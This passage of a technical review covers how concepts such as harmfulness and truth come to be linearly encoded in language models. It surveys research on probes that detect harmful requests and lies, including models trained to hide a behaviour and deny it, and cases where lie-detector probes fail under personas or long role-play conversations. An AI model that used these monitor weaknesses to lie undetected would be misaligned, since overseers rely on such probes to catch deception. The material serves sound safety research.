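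Wang and colleagues also showed that the score stays at 1 when the labels are scaled differently or when ReLU is replaced with functions such as tanh, although the proof for those functions needs a very wide network. For deeper networks, they found a solution with a score of 1 in the last hidden layer, but proved only that it is a strict local minimum, so a better solution with a different geometry might exist. The guarantee no longer holds when the parts of the input unrelated to the labels are stronger than the parts that match them, because in a nonlinear network the two compete to shape the hidden layer.

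### How many tasks a network needs

Training tasks rarely match the underlying factors one for one. For instance, whether a model should refuse a request may depend on both how dangerous the information is and how likely the user is to misuse it. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) asked when training on many such tasks reveals the factors behind them.

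In their setting, a network receives noisy observations of a point and answers several yes/no questions about it. The point's $D$ coordinates are the factors, and each question is about which side of a flat boundary the point lies on. They proved that if the observations contain some noise and at least $D$ questions have independent boundaries, a network that gives the correct probability for every answer must encode its best estimate of the point. If the network turns its internal state into probabilities with a sigmoid-like function, a linear probe can approximately recover the factors.

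The proof uses the probability that a point lies beyond a boundary to calculate its estimated distance from that boundary. Suppose the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the network outputs a probability of 84% that the point lies beyond a boundary, its estimate must be one standard deviation, or 0.2, past it. If the network outputs 84% for both $x_1 > 0$ and $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0$, the first probability gives $x_1 = 0.2$, and the second then gives $x_2 = 0.1$. With only one of these probabilities, the estimate could be anywhere along a line. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the distances could not be calculated.

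Vafidis and colleagues tested the prediction on recurrent networks and on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which they trained on numerical sequences. They fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of a two-factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. For recurrent networks, the decoder explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when fitted on examples from the whole space. With more factors, performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were as many tasks as factors. The transformers did almost perfectly when there were at least as many tasks as factors.

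The theorem guarantees perpendicular directions for the factors only when tasks greatly outnumber factors, though the transformers developed them with fewer tasks. More noise during training also helped, and recurrent networks trained on three tasks with extra noise generalised as well as those trained on twelve with less. These results suggest that a single harmfulness label may not be enough to separate harmfulness from topic, language and framing in safety training, and that labelling those other factors would also help.

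### When the targets depend on context

Training targets for language models are rarely as simple as those in these proofs. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests one way when the user asks plainly and another way during role-play. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how such targets affect the abstraction score and how the score changes during training.

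Their theory has two yes/no concepts. With harmfulness $h$ and role-play $r$ as before, the average activation for each of the four kinds of request can always be written as

$$\mu(h,r) = m_0 + h\,m_H + r\,m_R + hr\,m_{HR}.$$

The vector $m_H$ is the signal mode, the part of harmfulness that is the same in both contexts. The vector $m_{HR}$ is the interaction mode, the part that changes sign between them. Moving from harmless to harmful changes the activation by $2(m_H - m_{HR})$ in plain requests and by $2(m_H + m_{HR})$ in role-play. If the two modes are perpendicular, as the theory assumes, the cosine between these directions is

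$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert m_{HR}\rVert^2}{\lVert m_H\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $m_H = (3,0)$ and $m_{HR} = (0,1)$, then $\nu$ is $1/9$ and the score is 0.8. The square has $\nu = 0$ and the tetrahedron has $\nu = 1$.

The same ratio is written $\nu_x$ for the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ for its targets. If the targets are only $h$ and $r$, then $\nu_y = 0$. Adding a third target, $0.5\,hr$, raises $\nu_y$ to $0.25$.

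Yang and colleagues began with a linear network with one hidden layer, and assumed that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Each mode then grows separately. If $\lambda$ is the strength of a mode in the hidden layer (its squared length, up to a constant), and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are its strengths in the inputs and targets, then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

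where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. Late in training, $\gamma\lambda$ is much larger than 1 and the right-hand side is close to $2\lambda_x\lambda_y/(\gamma\lambda)$. This makes $\lambda^2$ grow at a steady rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$, so $\lambda$ itself becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y}$. Dividing the interaction strength by the signal strength gives $s = \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, and the final score is

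$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

In a linear network, the score therefore reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Targets with no interaction can fully compensate for inputs in which harmfulness looks different in each context.

### From the score to a probe's errors

The score also predicts how well a probe transfers. Fit a probe on plain requests by using their harmfulness direction as its weights, then apply it to role-play. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the average harmful and harmless role-play requests, measured in standard deviations of the probe's scores. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, the probe misclassifies a share

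$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\,\alpha}{2}\right)$$

of the role-play requests, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. At a score of 0 the probe is right half the time, and at a negative score it does worse than guessing.

As an invented example, take $\nu_x = 1$ and $\delta = 4$, and vary only the interaction in the targets.

| $\nu_y$ | $s$ | Abstraction score | Transfer error | Harmful role-play caught at 1% false alarms |
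|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 9% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 95% |

If the noise is the same in all directions, a probe fitted on role-play itself would misclassify only about 2% of role-play examples in every row, so the three models differ only when a probe fitted in one context is used in another.

The error formula places the threshold midway between the two role-play averages. In the theory, role-play shifts all requests in a direction perpendicular to the probe's weights, so the threshold from plain requests is already correct. In a real model, role-play may also shift harmless requests towards the harmful side. Even with a perfect score, the monitor would then raise many false alarms until the developer adjusted the threshold.

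### Starting weights and depth

The final score applies after very long training. Before then, the score depends on the size of the starting weights. When the weights start small, each mode at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. If the signal has the larger product, it grows much larger than the interaction, and the score comes close to 1 even if its final value is much lower. The interaction catches up later. Yang and colleagues proved that the time spent near 1 grows logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, so with tiny weights a training run may end before the score falls. With very large starting weights, a score that starts below its final value never rises much above it.

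A developer might therefore get a more consistent harmfulness direction by stopping training early, but the theory is least reliable for early training because it assumes that the output weights are always optimal. When the team trained both sets of weights at the same speed, the score followed a different path at first and only later became similar to the score under that assumption.

Depth changes the balance between inputs and targets. In a linear network with $L$ hidden layers whose modes grow in step across layers, the last hidden layer ends with

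$$\nu = \nu_x^{\,1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{\,L/(L+1)}.$$

The score depends more on the targets as hidden layers are added. For $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, it rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.48 with three, and approaches 0.6, the targets' own score, in very deep networks. In the role-play example, three layers would cut the transfer error from 25% to 17%, and no depth would bring it below about 12%. Lowering $\nu_y$ to 0.04 with a single layer does better than any depth at $\nu_y = 0.25$. If the targets depend on context more than the inputs do, extra layers lower the score.

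Across a network's layers, the geometry of the representations changes gradually from that of the inputs to that of the last hidden layer. When the targets are cleaner than the inputs, a probe on a late layer should transfer better than one on an early layer.

### What ReLU changes

With ReLU, clean labels are no longer enough. Yang and colleagues analysed an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, in which both concepts have equally strong signals. With $\nu_y = 0$, the final score is 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. The score is about 0.47 at $\nu_x = 2$ and close to 0 at $\nu_x = 3.5$. As $\nu_x$ grows further, the score approaches $-1$, which means the two contexts have opposite harmfulness directions. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, raises the threshold. If it multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, the score stays at 1 until $\nu_x = 2.25$.

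These scores are for the ReLU's inputs, and its outputs are usually less consistent. According to the attenuation law in the same paper, applying a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or the S-shaped error function in an infinitely wide network of this kind never moves the score further from 0, and generally moves it closer. For two equally strong concepts centred on zero, ReLU reduces a score of 1 to $1/(\pi-1)$, or about 0.47.

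This result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, who proved a score of 1 after the ReLU, because the neurons in the two networks receive different inputs. Consider a neuron that adds harmfulness and role-play. Its input $h + r$ is 2 for harmful role-play, $-2$ for harmless plain requests and 0 for the other two kinds. After the ReLU, it responds only to harmful role-play, so harmfulness changes its output in role-play but not in plain requests. A neuron that receives $h$ alone outputs 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones in both contexts. The neurons in the infinitely wide network combine the concepts in random proportions, so most of them behave like the first neuron to some degree. The optimal network of Wang and colleagues can be as narrow as $2d$ neurons, and each neuron receives a single label.

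For two labels, both results give the same condition on the inputs. "Target-aligned" means $\nu_x \le 1$, which is also the range in which the infinitely wide network reaches a score of 1 before the ReLU. Unstructured inputs, where the four kinds of request are all equally dissimilar, have $\nu_x = 1$, exactly at the threshold. Clean labels are therefore enough for unstructured inputs, but may fail if harmfulness in the inputs already looks more different than alike across contexts.

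### Tests on trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested the linear theory on small ResNets, a type of deep image network. Each image showed a red or blue cube or sphere, with the floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varied at random. The team set the strength of the interaction in the targets and averaged over 20 training runs per setting. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the highest score reached in training. The final score rose as depth increased from two to eight blocks of layers, and later layers of the eight-block network scored higher than earlier ones. These networks use ReLU and have many layers, so the agreement suggests that the trends hold well beyond the assumptions of the proofs, though it doesn't confirm the exact formulas.

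The team tested the attenuation law on two large pretrained models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 E2B for text. Both use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the proof does not cover. The team removed the nonlinearity from one block at a time, without retraining, and measured the block's resulting activations. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at all 24 layers.

For Gemma, the concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 translated word pairs for each. Removing the nonlinearity from the final block raised the score for every concept, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The team also fitted probes on 40 word pairs per concept and tested them on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, though accuracy for one concept, French and Spanish, fell from 85.0% to 83.8%.

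A probe can evidently be 94% accurate with a score near 0.2. The Gemma score compares individual word pairs, so anything peculiar to a word lowers it, whereas the scores in the theory compare averages over many examples. The gain of about one percentage point supports the idea that nonlinearities make concept directions less consistent. It does not show that supervision makes them more consistent, because nobody changed the training of either model. No experiment in the paper used harmful requests or deception.

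### Obstacles in language models

A developer who fine-tunes a model on labelled requests can reproduce some of these conditions by collecting harmful and harmless examples in both plain and role-play form, in equal numbers, and using the same harmfulness label in both. This becomes difficult with many labels, because ten yes/no labels have 1,024 combinations and some may rarely occur. If most role-play examples in the data are harmful, a model can predict harmfulness partly from role-play, and the theorems no longer apply. People also disagree about which requests are harmful, and if they disagree more about role-play requests, the labels will contain an interaction between harmfulness and role-play.

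Pretraining offers less control. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ can be sizeable in next-token prediction, because each target is one sample from the many tokens that could have come next. They suggest that ReLU-like networks may still do well if the inputs have enough clear structure, which would make the choice of text more important than the choice of labels. Text also contains an unknown and probably very large number of factors, whereas the theory of Yang and colleagues covers two. Wang and colleagues assume that every factor has a label, and the result of Vafidis and colleagues requires at least as many tasks as factors.

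The proofs for nonlinear networks mostly cover a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has dozens of layers and passes information between tokens. The guarantees also apply to global minima or unlimited training, which real training runs don't reach. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already represents harmfulness in some way. If pretrained weights act like large starting weights in the theory, a short fine-tuning run could teach the model to output the right label while leaving the harmfulness directions in its middle layers almost as inconsistent as before. None of these papers tested whether this happens.

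## How linearly harmfulness and deception are encoded without special training

A developer gains little from training for readability if linear probes already detect a concept well in ordinary models. Harmfulness probes usually do well on texts like their training examples but can fail on new datasets. Deception probes are harder to judge because researchers often can't tell whether a model is being deceptive.

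### Harmful requests

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, fitted probes on eight small models without changing the models' weights. Four of the models generate text and have about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The other four, including BERT, are encoders, which turn text into vectors. At each layer, the team computed

$$w \propto S_W^{-1}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0),$$

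where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts, and $S_W$ measures how much activations vary within each class. The team kept the layer where this direction had the highest AUC on 100 validation prompts, then fitted a linear probe there on 500 prompts.

With Llama-3.2-3B, the largest generative model tested, the F1 score was 0.990 for finance, 0.978 for law, 0.928 for education and 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. It was 0.878 for prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) and 0.749 for ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. The ToxiGen score is weak because a detector that flags everything gets 0.67 when half the texts are toxic. In 16 languages other than English, with 200 training prompts each, scores ranged from 0.750 for Arabic to 0.835 for German.

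The probes beat dedicated safety classifiers such as Granite Guardian, which scored 0.875 on finance. However, each probe was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark it was tested on, while the team used the classifiers without further training.

Despite the paper's title, the team fitted a separate probe for each domain and language. The scores therefore don't show whether a probe fitted on finance would work on education, or whether one fitted on German would work on Arabic. A model that arranged harmfulness and language like the tetrahedron could produce the same results.

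Ermellino and colleagues also subtracted the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, and the same probe then classified nearly all of them as safe. They present this as evidence that the direction plays a causal role in the model's decisions. But subtracting $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ always lowers the probe's score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, so the label must flip once $\alpha$ is large enough, whether or not the model uses that direction.

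### Shared and separate directions

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared the directions for different kinds of harm. They fitted a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each category had ten harmful prompts, with ten prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca as the harmless baseline. The probes' average accuracy on held-out examples was 0.90.

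The team then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{55}^2} \ge 0.95.$$

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the probes mostly share one direction, though they can still differ a little. If each weight vector were the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a private vector of length 0.2, all perpendicular to one another, $\sigma_1^2$ would still make up 96% of the total. Part of the shared direction may also come from differences in style, rather than harmfulness, between the Alpaca prompts and the harmful prompts.

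One direction can work well on average and still miss most of one category. In an invented example, suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and that harmless texts average 0. Fraud moves the activation by 4 along a shared direction. Implicit hate speech moves it by 1 along that direction and by 4 along a direction of its own. A probe that reads the shared direction with a threshold of 2 raises false alarms on 2% of harmless texts. It catches 98% of fraud but only 16% of implicit hate speech. If 95% of the harmful texts in a test set are fraud and the rest are implicit hate speech, the probe catches 94% of them. A probe fitted on implicit hate speech alone would catch 98% of it.

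The 55 probes did much worse on new datasets. Shah and colleagues combined them by taking the highest score, and tested the combined probe on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. Accuracy averaged 0.65, or 0.60 for probes on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to). Probes on the early and late layers tended to classify harmful requests as safe. A shared direction across categories within one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on requests from other datasets.

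The team also removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted new probes, which were again accurate. Some information about harmfulness therefore lies outside the directions the first probes used. This doesn't prove that harmfulness needs many dimensions, because deleting a different direction might have removed more of this information. For example, suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by $(1,1)$, and the probe relies on the first coordinate because the second is noisier. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the difference in the second. LEACE avoids this problem by making the two averages equal.

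### Model width and prompt format

Larger models may encode abstract concepts more linearly. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) found that probes for positive and negative emotion were clearly more accurate on models whose activations had more than 2,000 dimensions than on narrower models. They tested emotion because the small models had no safety-trained versions. The models also differed in family and total size, so width may not be the cause.

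*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) studied 11 models and found that their representations of texts on six scientific topics were linearly separable, especially in deeper layers. The separation was stronger under prompts that elicited structured reasoning or alignment behaviour, even when the surface content stayed the same. If the same held for harmfulness, a developer might make it easier for linear probes to read just by changing the prompt. The team also built a detector for malicious requests, but it used a small nonlinear network, so its success is little evidence that a linear probe would work.

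A probe can also separate prompts for a trivial reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. A test with shuffled labels ruled out chance, but differences in task format explained the whole result, and the model's reasoning behaviour did not differ between the three types. Similarly, if a prompt includes an instruction to behave safely, a probe might detect the instruction instead of any change in how the model represents harm.

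### When a false statement is a lie

Researchers can label a harmful request by reading it, but reading a false statement doesn't show whether it is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex.

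Instructed lies are easier to label. Cooney and colleagues first ask a trivia question under a neutral prompt and keep it only if the model answers correctly. They then ask it again with a prompt that encourages lying through an instruction, social pressure or a role to play. A false answer is then probably a lie, since the model answered correctly before. The label can still be wrong, because the model may adopt a false belief along with the role.

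To identify strategic deception, a researcher has to know more than whether a statement is false. Suppose an AI agent reports that its code passed every test when one test failed. The agent may have overlooked the failure, or may have learned to end every report that way. To call the report a lie, the researcher has to know that the agent had detected the failure. To call it strategic deception, the researcher also has to know that the agent meant to mislead the user for some purpose.

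Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore label only the lies that some method already exposes, and a probe that detects these well may miss better-hidden ones.

### Instructed lies

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with "True" or "False". The system prompt told the model to be truthful, told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or gave no such instruction. Models differed greatly in how well they obeyed the deceptive instruction. Under it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged only 10% of simple statements correctly, while Mistral-7B judged 92% correctly. Labelling every answer under that instruction as a lie would therefore have mislabelled most of Mistral's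 answers.

The team fitted probes on the last activation before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probes predicted the answer well under all three instructions, and accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. On more complex statements, Gemma's results with ordinary logistic regression fluctuated strongly from layer to layer. In plots of the two directions with the most variance, true and false statements formed separate clusters for simple facts about cities but overlapped for less uniform claims from open-domain datasets. This overlap is weak evidence against linear readability, because a probe can use any direction.

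Predicting a model's answer is different from detecting a lie. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $o$ be $+1$ if the model answers "True" and $-1$ if it answers "False". The answer is a lie when $to = -1$. If the model has one direction for $t$ and another for $o$, lying is the XOR of the two, and no linear probe can read it from those two coordinates. A linear lie detector works only if the model also represents something closer to lying itself.

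Long and colleagues found large differences between activations under the deceptive and truthful instructions, while activations under the neutral and truthful instructions were similar. But the deceptive prompt contained words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", which could account for some of the difference.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wanted probes that would also detect deception nobody had directly requested. They trained one probe on scientific facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The facts were the same in both cases, so only the instruction determined the label. They trained another on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

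They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%.

### Lies that models learn in training

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model mentions its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answers. One treats every user as a woman. It translates "I went" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. To check that the beliefs generalised beyond the training examples, the team gave the models new tasks where gender mattered indirectly. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the trained belief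 in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%.

The team compared the instruction-based probe with a new one that reads the model's activation as the model answers "Did you lie?". They fitted new probes for every model, so the results aren't due to probe drift. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest.

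| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes had a median AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers more often than the first probe's near-chance accuracy suggests. The first probe's threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, was badly placed for these models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

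To test whether training caused the failures on the models with a gender secret, the team gave the original models the same secret in a prompt. The instruction-based probe still performed near chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning reduced its accuracy. Across 31 models, both probes tended to detect instructed lies better in more capable models, but no comparable test exists for trained lies.

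### What lie detectors detect

Probes can also rely on several shortcuts to detect instructed lies. Only the lie follows the instruction, so a probe may learn to detect obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for such shortcuts, using 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the default belief, meaning what the normal assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

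At first, every lie followed a persona prompt and every truthful answer followed a normal one, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The team then placed both kinds of answer after the persona prompt. A separate test contrasted truthfulness with instruction-following. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

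| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The team trained the last probe itself, using true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, along with questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. The labels always reflected factual truth, so the probe could not rely on whether an answer followed the prompt. Its score of 0.976 with personas is better evidence than its perfect score in the last column, because its training data included no personas. On two Gemma models, its AUC with personas never fell below 0.900.

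All the probes in the table are linear and read the same model. The earlier ones therefore failed largely because of how researchers had trained and applied them, and Llama-3.3-70B already encoded factual truth in a way that a better probe could read. But the new probe checks statements against known facts, so it would flag an actor who openly plays a flat-earther and could miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

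### Directions that flip during a conversation

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may later give the opposite answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, supplied either answer and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the correct and wrong answers, the margin is

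$$\sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

If a question's correct answer scores 3 and its wrong answer scores $-2$, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 5.

The truth probe's margin turned negative after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model saw two questions with reversed answers. A probe for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way, so harmfulness probes might too. The truth probe might have been tracking only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the team added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data.

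The new probe withstood opposite day but still flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras above correct ones, while its results for general science questions stayed roughly stable. Similarly, the model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. A monitor using this probe would therefore have accepted the false answers about chakras.

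Another model had written this conversation, and Gemma only read it as its own. When the team had a similar conversation with Gemma itself about whether it was conscious, the probe flipped too. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, which would not require any lasting change in what it knows. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12B Gemma than in the 27B model, and the 4B model showed little, so larger models may be more prone to it. The team tested only a few conversations, and questions about consciousness have no agreed answers, although the chakra questions are less ambiguous.

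These flips seem to conflict with the persona results of von Klinski and colleagues, whose probe was also trained on reversed answers and stayed accurate. But their personas came from a single system prompt, and they applied the probe at the end of the answer. Nobody has tested that probe on long conversations like these.

### Before and after alignment training

In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that separates true statements from false ones seems to come mostly from pretraining, though ordinary fine-tuning might make other safety concepts more linear. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the pretrained base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and the fully trained Instruct model. In each, the truth direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and the three directions were very similar.

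The team fitted probes on five datasets of simple facts and tested them on a sixth, using each dataset in turn as the test. Average accuracy was 89.5% for the base model, 90.6% for the fine-tuned one and 92.7% for Instruct. Most of the gain came from statements about cities, where accuracy rose from 81.1% to 94.7%. Instruct did worse than the base model on two of the six datasets. Probes from the base model averaged 93.2% on Instruct's activations, slightly better than Instruct's own probes. A developer could therefore reuse a truth probe after this kind of training, but the training made truth only slightly easier to read. These tests cover factual truth, and there is no comparable evidence for deception.

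The direction for refusing requests changed much more. Du and colleagues subtracted average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, and chose the layer and token position where the resulting direction had the strongest effect on refusal. The base model's direction was not very similar to the trained models' directions. Removing Instruct's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

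A model's refusals can change without any change in how well it represents harm. A base model may encode that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. Du and colleagues did not compare harmfulness probes before and after training, so it remains unclear whether alignment training makes harmfulness easier for probes to read.

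## How pretraining data makes some concepts linear

The truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B seems to come mostly from ordinary pretraining, in which the model is trained only to predict the next token and nobody labels statements as true or false. If labels give a concept a consistent direction, something in the pretraining text must be taking their place.

### Concepts that decide the next word

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave an early account for language models in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that a set of yes/no concepts underlies every text. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as sex. The next token, "king" or "queen", determines the rest. As in the theory of Park and colleagues, the model scores each token $y$ by the dot product $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$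 of a context vector $\lambda$ and a token vector $\gamma(y)$.

One push towards a single direction comes from the statistics of the text. Suppose that in every context that leaves sex open, the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same as the odds of "man" against "woman". The log-odds are dot products with $\lambda$, so

$$\lambda\cdot\big[(\gamma(\text{king})-\gamma(\text{queen}))-(\gamma(\text{man})-\gamma(\text{woman}))\big]=0$$

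for all of these contexts. The two differences between word vectors must then be equal, apart from any part that is perpendicular to every such context. The odds do match when sex is statistically independent of the other concepts, but in real text it often isn't. For instance, most of the rulers in history books are men.

Gradient descent also helps make concepts linear, even without matching odds. Some contexts settle the concept. For example, "king" is almost impossible after "She rules the kingdom as its". The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "king" a probability close to zero only if its score is far below the score for "queen", so training keeps widening the gap. Suppose that contexts that call for a male word have the vector $(1,2)$ and those that call for a female word have $(-1,2)$. If training continues long enough, the difference between the vectors for "king"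 and "queen" will point in the direction that separates these two contexts with the largest margin, which is $(1,0)$. The difference between "man" and "woman" will point in the same direction, whatever the initial word vectors were.

Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss with one concept and fixed context vectors. When the context and word vectors are both trained, and start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors also lines up with the difference between the word vectors. In simulations with three to seven concepts, a concept's directions in the word vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

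The team also tested LLaMA-2-7B, using sentences from books in pairs of languages. They compared the average difference between contexts in two languages, such as French and Spanish, with the directions for 27 concepts measured on word pairs. The French–Spanish difference aligned more closely with the directions for related word concepts than with those for unrelated ones, which partly supports the theory, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

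*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect without assuming any underlying concepts. If two contexts can be followed by exactly the same set of tokens, their vectors end up pointing in the same direction, even if one context is usually followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The proof requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and training until the loss can fall no further. The tests were small. One used a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 children's stories.

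Both theories describe the last layer and concepts that affect the next token. "King" and "queen" differ in little besides sex, but it is hard to name two tokens that differ only in whether the preceding text was harmful. If representing harmfulness or truth benefits the model, it is probably by helping it predict text further ahead.

### What the architecture adds

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's design forces it to represent concepts linearly. Attention passes information through a matrix as it moves it between token positions, and the last layer uses another matrix to turn the activation into token scores. Both matrices compute weighted sums. If a weighted sum has to give the same result in every context where a concept is present, the activations in those contexts must have the same component along the weights.

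The theorem assumes that a linear readout of the concept exists, so it can't explain why one forms. It also allows the tetrahedron layout described earlier, in which a probe reads parity perfectly even though small and large digits have perpendicular parity directions. The argument therefore covers only whether a probe can read a concept in the contexts it was fitted on, not whether it will work in new ones.

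In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the team trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%. The probe succeeded in runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. A model with a nonlinear output layer can therefore learn a task well without making the answer linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not cover features that work through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which tokens receive attention.

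### Why a model would track truth

For truth, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific explanation, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the next one.

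To study this, the team built an artificial language in which each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, there are 100 possible attributes, and a model has memorised the correct attribute for every subject. If the model ignores whether the first statement was true, its best prediction gives the correct second attribute a probability of $0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802$ and each of the others 0.002. The table gives its average loss on the last token in nats, the unit used when loss is calculated with natural logarithms.

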